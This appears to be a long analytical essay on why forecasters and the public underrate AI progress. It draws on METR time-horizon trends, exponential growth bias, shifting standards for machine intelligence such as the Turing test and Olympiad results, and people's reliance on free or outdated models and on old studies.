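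|---|---|---|
| LEAP's median expert (implied) | 216 days | 3.4 hours |
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.7 hours |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 5.8 hours |
| METR, estimate of November 2026 | about 110 days | 7.5 hours |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 10.9 hours |

The November estimate, a doubling about every 3.6 months, comes from Kinniment and colleagues, so the panel could not have used it. METR had published its other estimates almost three months before the survey. All of METR's doubling times are for 50% success, while LEAP asked about 80%, but METR describes the two trends as very similar. Todd's forecast of six hours, with a range of roughly five to nine, is close to the trend since 2023.

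By April 2026, the panel had much better evidence for fast growth than Todd had in early 2025, though panelists who distrusted the faster trends had some grounds. On METR's revised figures, the best horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320 in about nine months of 2025, doubling every 3.7 months. METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 107 to 161 days, which excludes both the old trend and the pace that the panel implied. However, that doubling time had fallen from 165 days to 131 when METR changed its tasks, largely because estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In October, too late for the panel, Fithian added another reason for doubt: two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so models may have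 moved through that range unusually fast. Yet growth did not slow once models were past that range, as the rise from 60 minutes to 320 shows.

On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Part of that jump may be noise. METR (2026) puts the usual error for a single model at a factor of about two in either direction, though comparisons between models are somewhat more precise. But the panel was forecasting the measured figure, noise included. Even if the horizon only doubled every 196 days, as in the old trend, it would grow from the new figure to about seven hours by the end of the year. That forecast is probably a little high, because a new record tends to lie above the trend.

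### Compounding growth read as a straight line

Exponential growth bias is the habit of projecting compounding growth as if it were nearly linear. The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* argues that this bias keeps AI forecasts low. Something that doubles twice a year grows about a millionfold in ten years, which few people would guess from its first few doublings. The post compares AI with the early spread of COVID-19, when a few hundred cases seemed harmless, and with solar power, whose growth forecasters underestimated for years. These examples make the bias plausible, but they don't show that people who forecast AI for a living share it. The XPT's forecasters made the opposite error on carbon removal and hydrogen, expecting far more growth than occurred.

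LEAP's survey allows a more direct check, because respondents also forecast when a model would first reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in the rest of 2026. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would pass eight hours in about September 2027, but if it kept adding the same number of hours each month, it would get there in the summer of 2028, the year they chose. Their two answers fit linear growth much better than exponential growth.

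The experts' answers imply even slower growth than a straight line would. A straight line through their forecast for 2026 reaches eight hours in about September 2028, more than a year before their median date. Forecasting Research Institute figures for the public show the same pattern. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was three hours, and a straight line through it reaches eight hours in 2029, eight years before the public's date. Exponential growth bias alone would not produce a forecast below the straight line, so many panelists must have expected progress to slow down, or doubted that anyone would measure such long tasks reliably. The medians also come from two separate questions, and the median respondent on one may not be the median respondent on the other. The straight-line pattern among superforecasters therefore suggests exponential growth bias, but it could also come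 from forecasters who understood compounding and gave some weight to a slowdown.

### Old figures and hard-looking tasks

A forecaster can choose a sensible growth rate and still guess too low by applying it to an outdated figure. In the AI Digest survey, the median revenue forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the outdated starting figure in the survey. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. Had respondents applied their 3.4 multiple to the correct starting figure, they would have predicted about $22 billion. Measured in multiples, the outdated figure accounts for nearly half of the error, and faster-than-expected growth accounts for the rest.

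This calculation assumes that people reasoned from the number they saw, and their written explanations only partly confirm it. Of the 33 that Epoch AI read, 22 were vague, referring to extending previous trends without specifying which ones. An old starting figure also doesn't always lead to a low forecast. Some respondents forecast SWE-bench Verified from 55%, because the survey didn't include o3's higher score until several weeks after it opened, and the median forecast was still too high.

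Epoch AI found that respondents forecasting scores on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity contests, often did not extend a trend. They wrote that the tasks looked very hard and then gave a number, without explaining how they got it from the difficulty. The median forecast allowed for only about half of the actual progress, measured in log-odds. Many respondents also forecast low because they thought AI companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores, which would bring more scrutiny. That was a wrong guess about companies, so it is little evidence of how people judge AI.

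Forecasters can also focus on the hardest way to meet a condition. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and the median forecast was a 30% chance. A model could earn the higher rating either by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training meaningfully better help to create a threat. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to enable new kinds of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they had not expected models to help beginners much, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met the condition for doing so.

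The actual score on RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, was 1.13. Respondents who forecast scores between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more on past rates of improvement than the others did. Those who forecast lower scores gave little reasoning, and one called their own forecast a naive guess. Some forecast scores above 1.82, roughly the best score the tasks allow. Even respondents who used past rates made different forecasts because they chose different data.

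### How far to trust a trend

If people go wrong by departing from trends, simple extrapolation should do at least as well. It did in the Forecasting Research Institute's XPT, but that result is weaker evidence for extrapolating AI progress than it sounds. Only four of the 38 resolved questions were about AI performance, and many of the others concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, for which extending the trend gives nearly the same forecast as assuming no change. Individual forecasters also failed to beat the rule that predicted no change, which would have missed all the large gains in AI.

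Older evidence also favours simple rules, though mostly from other fields. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) cites a long study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation did. The paper also notes that single breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that progress over longer periods has been very regular in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy, and in some areas of AI such as computer vision.

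Forecasts of faster progress than the trend can also be wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in August 2025 that there had seemed to be a reasonably strong case for very fast progress that year, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. On that view, the 50% horizon might have reached eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two. Progress had still sped up. Greenblatt estimated that horizons had doubled every 135 days so far in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. Cotra may have overcorrected too. After the surprise of February 2026, Cotra guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The longest that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November was 27 hours, but they used new and harder tasks, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

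Other researchers have argued that the slowdown had already begun. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models and found that growth had passed its fastest point on June 6, 2025. They proposed that AI progress is the product of separate technologies, each with its own S-curve. Gains from larger models and more data were levelling off when companies began training models to reason step by step, which kept the total growing. Without a further breakthrough, the total would level off too. Ge and colleagues offered this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, which they did not rule out.

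Their simple S-curve failed within two weeks of the paper's date. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point, which in this case was around June 2025. METR's estimates for the best models released around then were 94 and 109 minutes, putting the ceiling between three and four hours. METR then put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its confidence interval was 5.3 hours. This does not refute the argument about successive technologies, because a new source of progress may have arrived or the gains from reasoning may have lasted longer than the fit suggested.

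METR had warned that the early part of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth, so tiny differences in the data can lead to completely different estimates of the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* makes the same point about the saying that all exponentials eventually become S-curves. The saying is true of epidemics, which slow down once most people have caught the disease, but it doesn't show when growth will slow. A forecaster who predicts a slowdown soon needs a reason to expect it, such as a shortage of chips or money.

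Growth can also speed up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI itself. They had not expected this, although they were among the forecasters who predicted the fastest progress. If AI continues to accelerate AI research, even forecasts that extend the current trend will be too low.

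Extending the recent fast trend risks a larger error than extending the older, slower one. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year, so a forecaster who extends that trend for a year will be ten times too high if growth stops on the day of the forecast. A forecaster who uses the older trend, a doubling every 196 days, will be 3.6 times too high if growth stops and 2.7 times too low if the fast trend continues. A forecaster who thinks a sudden stop is a real possibility therefore has a good reason to predict less than the fast trend, even while expecting it to continue.

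## Changing the standard after a test is passed

When an AI system passes a test, some people give the result little weight because they decide that the task never needed intelligence. This is the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. It could explain why people see a public result and do not revise their opinion of AI. But it does not always lead people to underrate what AI can do, since someone who denies that chess programs think may know exactly how well they play. The AI effect becomes a mistake about capability only when it changes what a person expects a system to do. For example, a critic might dismiss an exam result and then predict that the system will fail at tasks it can already do.

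### From checkers to language models

In *Machines Who Think*, first published in 1979, the historian Pamela McCorduck recalls that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve simple, informal problems, a chorus of critics answered, "That's not thinking" (quoted in Daring Fireball, 2016). Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, also from 1979, credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with a shorter version: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Taken literally, this means that AI can never succeed, because each success removes a task from the definition.

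Chess went through every step of this process. People once assumed that a machine would have to think to play chess, because the only chess players they knew of were humans, who could also think about many other things. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through huge numbers of possible moves. Critics called this brute force rather than understanding, and reasoned that if brute force was enough, chess had never required intelligence.

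The strength of that reasoning depends on why the critics objected to the method. If they objected that it was mechanical, the same objection would rule out every program, because every program looks mechanical to someone who understands it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that people tend to regard AI systems as "just computation" once they know how they work. A better objection is that Deep Blue's method was narrow. Searching chess moves does not help a computer write a letter or plan a trip, so a win at chess is little evidence of those abilities.

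It is also unclear how many of Deep Blue's critics had changed their minds. In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus put the limit of machine ability between checkers and chess. The AI pioneer Seymour Papert attacks this distinction as a muddle in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (The Daily Papert). Two decades later computers could beat any amateur at chess, but Bolter (1984) reported that AI programmers already found the game "too mechanical and specialized" and wanted their machines to do something more. Someone who was unimpressed by Deep Blue in 1997 might have held the same view for 13 years.

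McCorduck's chorus of critics may therefore have had different members each time. Suppose every critic has a fixed standard and stops objecting when a machine meets it. After each success, the critics still objecting will be those with higher standards. To an AI researcher, it will look as if the critics keep raising their standard, even though no individual critic has changed theirs. Showing that a person changed standards requires their statements from before and after the result, and the famous anecdotes seldom include both.

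Some writers declined to call machines intelligent without underrating what they could do. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* calls computers unbeatable at checkers and chess and notes that one had trounced the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy*. It suggests marvelling at how much computers accomplish without genuine intelligence, since their methods seem nothing like human thought.

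Both objections to the method are harder to sustain against language models. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its search procedure and could explain it, but the procedure a language model uses to answer an exam question came from training, so a critic who calls it shallow has to show this with further tests. It is also not obviously narrow, since the same model can write software, summarise a contract and prove a theorem. The objection that it is mechanical is still common. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) quotes the Stanford psychologist Benoît Monin, who says that people responded to each advance by calling AI mere mimicry and pattern matching, and replies that people learn by imitation too.

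McCorduck came to believe that the definition of "thinking" was social rather than scientific, and that the intellectuals who had built their identity on intelligence were too old to contest it with any conviction. On that view, the dispute should have ended with them, but language models revived it.

### Experiments on people who read about AI

Monin and Erik Santoro tested whether news about AI changes people's idea of what it means to be human. They listed 20 human attributes, including ten that AI seemed to share, such as using logic, using language and recognising faces, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people supported the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was much larger for the distinctive attributes than for the shared ones, where it was small.

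About 800 other people then read an article on either "the artificial intelligence revolution" or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Santoro and Monin ran further experiments to check whether participants were responding to any humanlike description of a nonhuman thing, or guessing what the researchers wanted to find. Monin said the result was the same every time, even when participants were only told that AI was improving. The five studies had 5,111 participants.

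Santoro and Monin had expected participants to downgrade the attributes that humans share with AI, but participants considered logic and language as essential to being human as before. This result matters more for the AI effect, because McCorduck's critics withdrew credit from an ability once a machine had it, while these participants only gave more credit to the abilities that machines still lacked. The experiments also measured what people consider essentially human, not what they believe AI can do, so they do not show that reading about AI leads anyone to underrate it.

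The change may also have been small. A simple comparison between two groups of 400 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call small, so a statistically reliable result on this scale need not be large. Monin calls the change a "bump". The participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar.

Later experiments on related questions have had mixed results. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs et al., 2024) surveyed people before and after they read answers written by language models. Afterwards, participants rated their own abilities to act and to feel more highly, but considered these abilities less uniquely human. This result is compatible with the earlier finding, because someone can decide that feelings are less unique to humans but more essential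 to being human. But if participants were defending human uniqueness, they should have rated these abilities as more uniquely human.

*AI-induced dehumanization*, by Kim and McGill, suggests that how people respond to AI depends on which abilities it has. When AI systems showed social and emotional abilities, participants attributed a humanlike mind to them and then judged real people to be less human. When the systems had abilities no human could have, participants contrasted people with machines. News about AI could therefore narrow or widen the perceived gap between people and machines.

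*Defending humankind* (Millet et al., 2023) comes closer to McCorduck's original complaint, because it held the achievement constant. Across four experiments with 1,708 participants, people liked the same artwork less when its label attributed it to AI, because they found it less creative and felt less awe. The bias was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. These were judgments of taste, however, and taste matters much less when people judge a theorem or a working program.

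All of this evidence comes from general participants and may not apply to AI researchers or superforecasters, who think about such systems every day. Researchers could test this directly by asking informed observers which results would change their minds, waiting for a model to achieve some of them, and then questioning the same people again.

### When the test was a poor measure

People who revise a standard can often fairly argue that nobody could see what was wrong with the test until a machine passed it. Steve Newman, a software engineer, made this argument in 2023 in Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*. Some problems become visible only gradually. Engineers could not learn how a self-driving car copes with windblown trash until it could stay in its lane, or with fire crews until it had driven enough miles to meet some. Similarly, Newman thinks almost anyone in 2018 would have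 said that a top score on the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit, required substantial reasoning. Then GPT-4 did very well on it, apparently by combining shallow reasoning with an enormous store of knowledge.

Exams work for people because human abilities are correlated. Suppose that 90% of students who can reason well about biology pass an exam and only 5% of the others do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a student can reason well by 18. But if AI systems that reason well also pass 90% of the time, and a vast memory would let 60% of the others pass, a pass by an AI system multiplies the odds by only 1.5. That is much weaker evidence, though it should still raise the estimate a little. A critic whose doubt is unchanged by the result must believe that systems without the ability were just as likely to pass as systems with it.

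Newman's argument is stronger for chess than for the biology exam. Programmers knew that chess programs relied on search, but the claim that GPT-4 reasoned shallowly needs support other than the belief that language models cannot reason. Newman did identify what the passed tests had in common. They required no background information about a particular workplace, and a qualified person could do each part in a few minutes without backtracking. Newman contrasted them with large creative projects and expected human-level AI to take decades. The distinction was fair, but part of the forecast based on it now looks much too slow, because models have since completed software tasks that take people many hours and have solved open mathematical problems. Epoch AI's workplace trials suggest that the point about background information has held up better.

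*Summits and Goalposts* (2026) compares such tests to false summits, points on a mountain that look like the top until a climber reaches them. Its example comes from a class discussion of AI friendship. One student had close friends known only through text. Thinking about chatbots made the student realise that an unspoken assumption had always mattered in these friendships, which was that the friends would meet if one of them travelled near the other.

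To separate such discoveries from excuses, the essay uses a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. He called a research programme progressive if its revisions lead to new predictions, and degenerating if they only accommodate what is already known. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where to look for it, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe added more circles to the planets' paths, which only accommodated existing observations. A revised standard for AI is progressive if it leads to new predictions that could fail.

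The essay's best example of a fair revision is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills and built the original benchmark to measure it. The best models scored around 5%, while people solved nearly everything. OpenAI's o3 reached about 80% in late 2024, and Chollet and colleagues released a harder version in early 2025. The leading models came near human level on that version in about a year. A third version followed in March 2026, with interactive tasks that require exploring, setting goals and planning. GPT-5.5 initially scored 0.43% on it, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

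Chollet kept the same definition and announced each new test before models could pass it, so he did not change the standard after the fact. But test designers who look for tasks that current models fail will nearly always find some, so a very low starting score partly reflects how the tasks were chosen. The time models take to pass each version is better evidence of progress. They took about five years to pass the original and about one to pass its successor.

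Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, distinguishes more sharply between performance and understanding. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), she accepts that AI systems have won gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad and helped to solve long-standing problems, but denies that such results settle whether they understand anything as humans do. Tests designed for people rest on unstated assumptions, such as that no test-taker has memorised much of the internet. A system can also be right for the wrong reason. One neural network that classified skin lesions accurately relied partly on rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions.

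Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued the opposite, that predicting text very well requires an understanding of the world the text describes. Exam scores cannot decide between the two views. Mitchell names evidence that could help, such as tests with reworded questions and control experiments like those psychologists use with babies and animals. When researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, every model they tested did substantially worse. Anyone can rerun that experiment on newer models, so Mitchell's doubt has consequences that observers can check.

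### Telling fair revision from evasion

Four questions help to distinguish a critic who has learned something about a test from one who is avoiding its result:

- Did the critic state the standard before the result?
- Is the reason for dropping it independent of the result?
- Does the critic name a new standard that an AI system could meet?
- Would the critic have accepted a failure as evidence against AI?

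When an objection is raised matters less than whether it depends on who or what passed the test. Nobody knew about the rulers until after the skin-lesion network had done well, but they would be a reason to distrust any system's score on those photographs, including the score of a system the critic admired. The objection that a task can't have been hard because a machine did it applies only to successes by machines.

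The question about failure has a mathematical basis. Let *A* be the claim that a system has some ability. A consistent person's estimate before a test must equal the average of the estimates they would hold afterwards, weighted by the chance of each outcome:

P(*A*) = P(*A* | pass) × P(pass) + P(*A* | fail) × P(fail)

Suppose a critic gives *A* a 30% chance and the system a 20% chance of passing, and would lower the estimate for *A* to 25% if the system failed. To be consistent, the critic must then raise that estimate to 50% if the system passes, so a critic who would have cited a failure has to count a pass as evidence too.

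Some critics avoid this inconsistency by never counting performance as evidence. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* takes up Ada Lovelace's remark about a nineteenth-century computer design, that the machine can do whatever people know how to order it to perform. On this reading, every new feat shows progress by programmers, and no feat could show that a computer thinks. The position is consistent, but for the same reason, people who hold it can't use an AI system's failures as evidence or predict from the argument what the system will fail to do.

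### The Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a hidden person or machine. If the questioner cannot tell them apart, he argued, there is no good reason to deny that the machine thinks. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes experiments by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which some language models passed. When instructed to adopt a particular persona, GPT-4.5, a model from 2025, seemed human to judges more often than the real people did. Without those instructions, its rate fell to 36%. The rate was 23% for ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly rephrases what the user types, and 21% for OpenAI's much more capable GPT-4o.

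Critics had good reasons to stop treating the Turing test as a measure of thought. Well before GPT-4.5 or any other language model passed, an essay in The New Atlantis objected that Turing never argued for the premise that a machine able to convince people must be thinking. The experiments also supported the critics, because ELIZA ranked level with GPT-4o and a change of persona decided whether a model passed, neither of which should happen with a measure of thought.

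Revising the standard is fair only up to a point. Anyone who had cited clumsy chatbots as proof that machines cannot think should give the later success some weight. When well prompted, GPT-4.5 did pass for a person in typed conversation. Someone who still denied that ability because the Turing test is a poor test of thought would be underrating the model.

### Olympiad medals and open problems

When AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a result most forecasters had considered unlikely, a sceptic could reply that contests are not research. That reply does well on the four questions. In 2023, AI Impacts had already asked researchers about publishable theorems and famous unsolved problems as separate milestones. The reason also holds whoever wins the medals, because contest problems have known solutions that a gifted teenager can find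 in a few hours, while research problems may have no solution at all. The sceptic also names a new standard, which is solving an open problem. The medals should still have raised the sceptic's estimate of AI's mathematical ability, but not to the level of research.

By the end of 2026 AI had solved many open problems, most famously the Riemann hypothesis. Sceptics who had asked for this could not fairly go back to saying that AI only does contest mathematics. Those who had asked beforehand for fully independent work could still object that Alpöge had guided the AI. Anyone who added that condition only after the proof should at least say how much guidance is too much, and apply the same limit to human mathematicians with collaborators.

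Originality is harder to define. After an AI-written paper solved a problem in number theory, one participant in an online discussion called its key step "clever" but not "original". The mathematician Terence Tao thought the paper had inadvertently highlighted a tighter connection between two areas of mathematics. The participant may have had a real distinction in mind, but nobody can check it until somebody says what an original step would look like. One test would be to have mathematicians rate proofs for originality without knowing which ones came from AI.

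The poor-proxy defence is also much weaker here than it is for exams. Answers to a biology exam matter only as a sign of other abilities, but mathematicians wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for its own sake. The system could not have produced it from memory alone, because there was no earlier proof to memorise. A checked proof is valid however the system found it, so the result does not depend on Mitchell's question about understanding, which remains open.

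## Judging AI by free, older or weaker models

People also fail to revise their opinion of AI when they have never used the systems that produced the strong results. Many judge AI by trying it, but two careful people can ask the same product the same question on the same day and get answers from different models. If one of them reports that AI can't do the task, that may be true only of the model that answered.

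### One product name, several systems

Every answer costs a company money, so free users usually get a smaller model, or a limited number of questions to a larger one, while subscribers get stronger models and higher limits. Within a tier, a program called a router may choose the model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the version in ChatGPT combined a fast model, a slower one that reasons at length before answering, and a router that picked one for each question. Adding "think hard about this" to a question could be enough to trigger the slower model. Users who reached their limit got a smaller "mini" model.

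Settings and tools also change the result when the underlying model is the same. A reasoning model on a low setting stops working on a problem sooner. A model without tools has to multiply two long numbers by predicting the digits, while one with a code tool can write a short program and run it. A coding agent can also read the error message when its program fails and try again. Testing a model's programming in a plain chat window shows how good its first draft is, which may be a poor guide to what the same model can finish as an agent.

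Voice modes can mislead people even more, because speech makes a system seem advanced. In April 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many users assumed. When asked, it gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, which suggests a model from the generation of GPT-4o, released that May, though models can be wrong about themselves. Voice was already popular in January 2025, when Rainie (2025) surveyed 500 American users of language models for *Close encounters of the AI kind* and found that 65% had held a spoken conversation with one, including 34% who did so regularly.

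Models that only a company's own staff can use are at the other extreme. VandeHei and Allen note that the large AI companies also see early training data on future models months in advance. Even on METR's fastest trend, with time horizons doubling every 89 days, a model six weeks ahead has a horizon only about 40% longer. On the same trend, a company that held a model back for six months would be ahead by a factor of about four.

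Free users can be much further behind, though falling prices keep improving what they get. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes an estimate by David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years. If a company is willing to spend *r* times as much on a subscriber's question as on a free user's, free users should reach the subscriber's level after about

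ln *r* / ln 13 years

That is five months if *r* is 3, one year if it is 13 and nearly two years if it is 100. This is only a rough guide, because companies don't publish *r* and may keep some of the savings as profit.

### Karpathy's argument

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and a former director of AI at Tesla, argued in April 2026 that people's understanding of AI's capabilities was diverging. He wrote that many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and let it shape their views too much. They laughed at its invented facts and at viral videos of voice mode failing to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Those failures were real, but they came from old or free models, not the newest agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

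Karpathy also argued that even subscribers who pay $200 a month for the best model will see only modest improvement if they use it for searches, letters and advice, because the largest recent gains have been in technical work. One cause is reinforcement learning, which works better for programs, which can pass or fail a test, than for letters. The other is that businesses pay well for programming, so AI companies assign more staff to it. People who use the best agents professionally for programming, mathematics or research have watched them finish problems that would normally take days or weeks. In the passage that Willison quotes, Karpathy insists that both groups are describing something real, because voice mode fumbles very easy questions while the top-tier paid Codex model can spend an hour coherently restructuring an entire code base.

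The two parts of the argument describe different mistakes. Someone who has only used an old model has a false picture of what exists, which an afternoon with a better model could correct. The subscriber who writes letters may be right about letters, and is wrong only in assuming that programming has improved as little. Programmers can make the same mistake in the other direction, overrating AI if they assume that it has improved as much at design or advice as at code. Epoch AI's workplace trials, in which no model met the standard for an employee, suggest that this risk is real. Karpathy seems to have noticed it too, and wrote that the technical users were the most prone to "AI psychosis".

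Karpathy was generalising from posts on social media, and his argument still lacks a good test. Such a test would record which models people use, what they use them for and what they think AI can do, then compare their beliefs with benchmark results. One survey offers partial evidence against Karpathy's second point. IT之家's *Anthropic调研：约半数Claude用户称AI已可承担一半以上的工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, which found that expectations of how fast AI would improve were strikingly similar across industries, regions and years of experience. If technical workers see much faster progress than everyone else, their expectations should stand out. But people who choose to use Claude may resemble one another more than workers in general do.

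The same survey suggests that access to a good product is not enough to give people a high opinion of AI. Of these users, 33% said that AI could do between 30% and 60% of their work, 14% said between 60% and 90%, and about 4% said all of it. About half therefore put the share at 30% or more, although the article's headline says half or more of their work. The other half presumably gave a lower figure or no answer. Some of them may have been using a free version, and others may have jobs that AI does not suit.

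### How many people use the stronger systems

Most surveys of AI use count users without asking which model they use. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that in May 2026, 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Stewart reports that near-daily use has more than doubled. By such measures, someone who asks a free chatbot for recipes every morning is a heavy user.

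OpenAI began offering reasoning models in September 2024. Days after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. The Financial Times reported that October that about 5% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users paid for it. These figures imply that at most 1.3% of all users used a reasoning model on a typical day before GPT-5, and about 8% just afterwards. The calculation treats all subscribers as Plus users and assumes that they are no more active than free users. Even if it is off by a factor of two, only a small minority of users were using the kind of model behind that year's best results in mathematics and programming. The figures are more than a year old, and product changes may have raised or lowered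 usage since then.

Surveys of what people use AI for fit Karpathy's second point better. In Rainie's survey, 51% of users said they mainly used AI for informal learning for personal reasons, and 24% said they mainly used it for work. Programming can only be part of that 24%. With 500 respondents, each figure could be off by about four percentage points, which is too little to change the conclusion.

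The pattern is very different inside an AI company. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, AI agents working interactively with employees logged six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Zhou (2026) reports in *How AI Is Reshaping Work* that non-technical staff used AI for coding twice a month per person in August 2025 and 90 times a month by May 2026. A salesperson built a business dashboard in three to four hours, a job that would previously have taken engineers several days. These employees are not programmers, but they see the gains in programming that Karpathy thinks most users miss.

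None of these figures covers informed observers as a group. AI researchers and superforecasters probably use stronger models than the average person, but nobody seems to have measured this. An economist or doctor who comments on AI could be an expert in the field under discussion and still have formed their opinion of AI by using a free account.

### Reading old studies as current verdicts

A reader can also meet an old model without using one, by reading research about it. Researchers choose the models available when they begin, then spend months running the study, writing it up and waiting for review. Journalists and other researchers may cite the result for years afterwards. This publication lag matters little in a field that changes slowly, but METR's growth rates for time horizons show how quickly it adds up in AI. The table gives the factor by which the best model's horizon would exceed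 that of a model that led the field when a study tested it:

| Age of the tested model | Doubling every 196 days (trend since 2019) | Every 131 days (since 2023) | Every 89 days (since 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1 year | 3.6 | 6.9 | 17 |
| 2 years | 13 | 48 | about 290 |

These factors apply to software tasks, where progress has been unusually fast. Studies of things that improve slowly go out of date more slowly. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases, so an old measurement of reliability may describe current agents better than an old accuracy score does.

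In October 2024, Apple researchers published an experiment that added irrelevant details to arithmetic problems. The newest model they tested was OpenAI's o1-preview, released the month before. Someone who reads about the experiment in December 2026 and concludes that language models can't ignore an irrelevant sentence is judging AI by systems that are more than two years old. Newer models may have the same weakness, but only rerunning the experiment on them could show that.

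Opinion surveys have the same problem. In November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. The first results, published on June 12, 2026, showed that 64% feared people would lose their jobs to AI. By then METR's longest measured horizon had more than doubled since January, so even same-day newspaper coverage described opinions given before the newer models came out. A six-month delay is ordinary for a short description of public feeling, but it misleads readers who take the answers as a response to the newest models.

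Researchers can reduce this problem by stating the model and test date beside the finding, including in the summary that most people read. Publishing the test materials helps more, because others can then repeat the study on each new model. Readers can compare the older and newer models in the study. If the newest did much better than the oldest, the average across all of them was probably out of date when it was published.

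### Anthropic's survey of its staff and the public

If weaker models were the main reason people underrate AI, people who work with the strongest models every day should rate current systems much higher than others do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough check. In August 2026, the researchers asked mostly the same questions of American adults and the staff of Anthropic, which published the study.

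The polling company Morning Consult surveyed the adults online between August 11 and 23. After removing repeat respondents from 16,395 completed surveys, it had 10,980 people, and it weighted their answers to match the adult population by age, sex, race, education, region and income. Anthropic polled its own staff between August 9 and 12 and did not weight the 1,334 responses, which came from all departments. These details come from *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the full report. Half of the adults answered about 2027 and half about 2030, while all the staff answered about 2030.

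One set of questions listed eight tasks, from everyday emails to a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. Respondents were to ignore whether companies would really use it. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI could already do. They disagreed about how much time it saves and about what it will be able to do by 2030:

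| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (US figure: those who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 (US figure: workers) | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four fifths or more of their present job by 2030 (US figure: workers) | 5% | over half |

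Sacher and colleagues also entered each person's answers into an economic model to calculate the growth they implied. The median implied growth rate for the American economy in 2030 was 5.4% among the adults and 17.1% among the staff, and beliefs about time saved accounted for the largest part of the difference. At 17.1% a year, an economy doubles in about four and a half years. But even 5.4% is roughly twice the usual American rate, so the public's answers still imply a sizeable effect from AI. Both figures depend on Anthropic's economic model, because the respondents did not forecast growth themselves.

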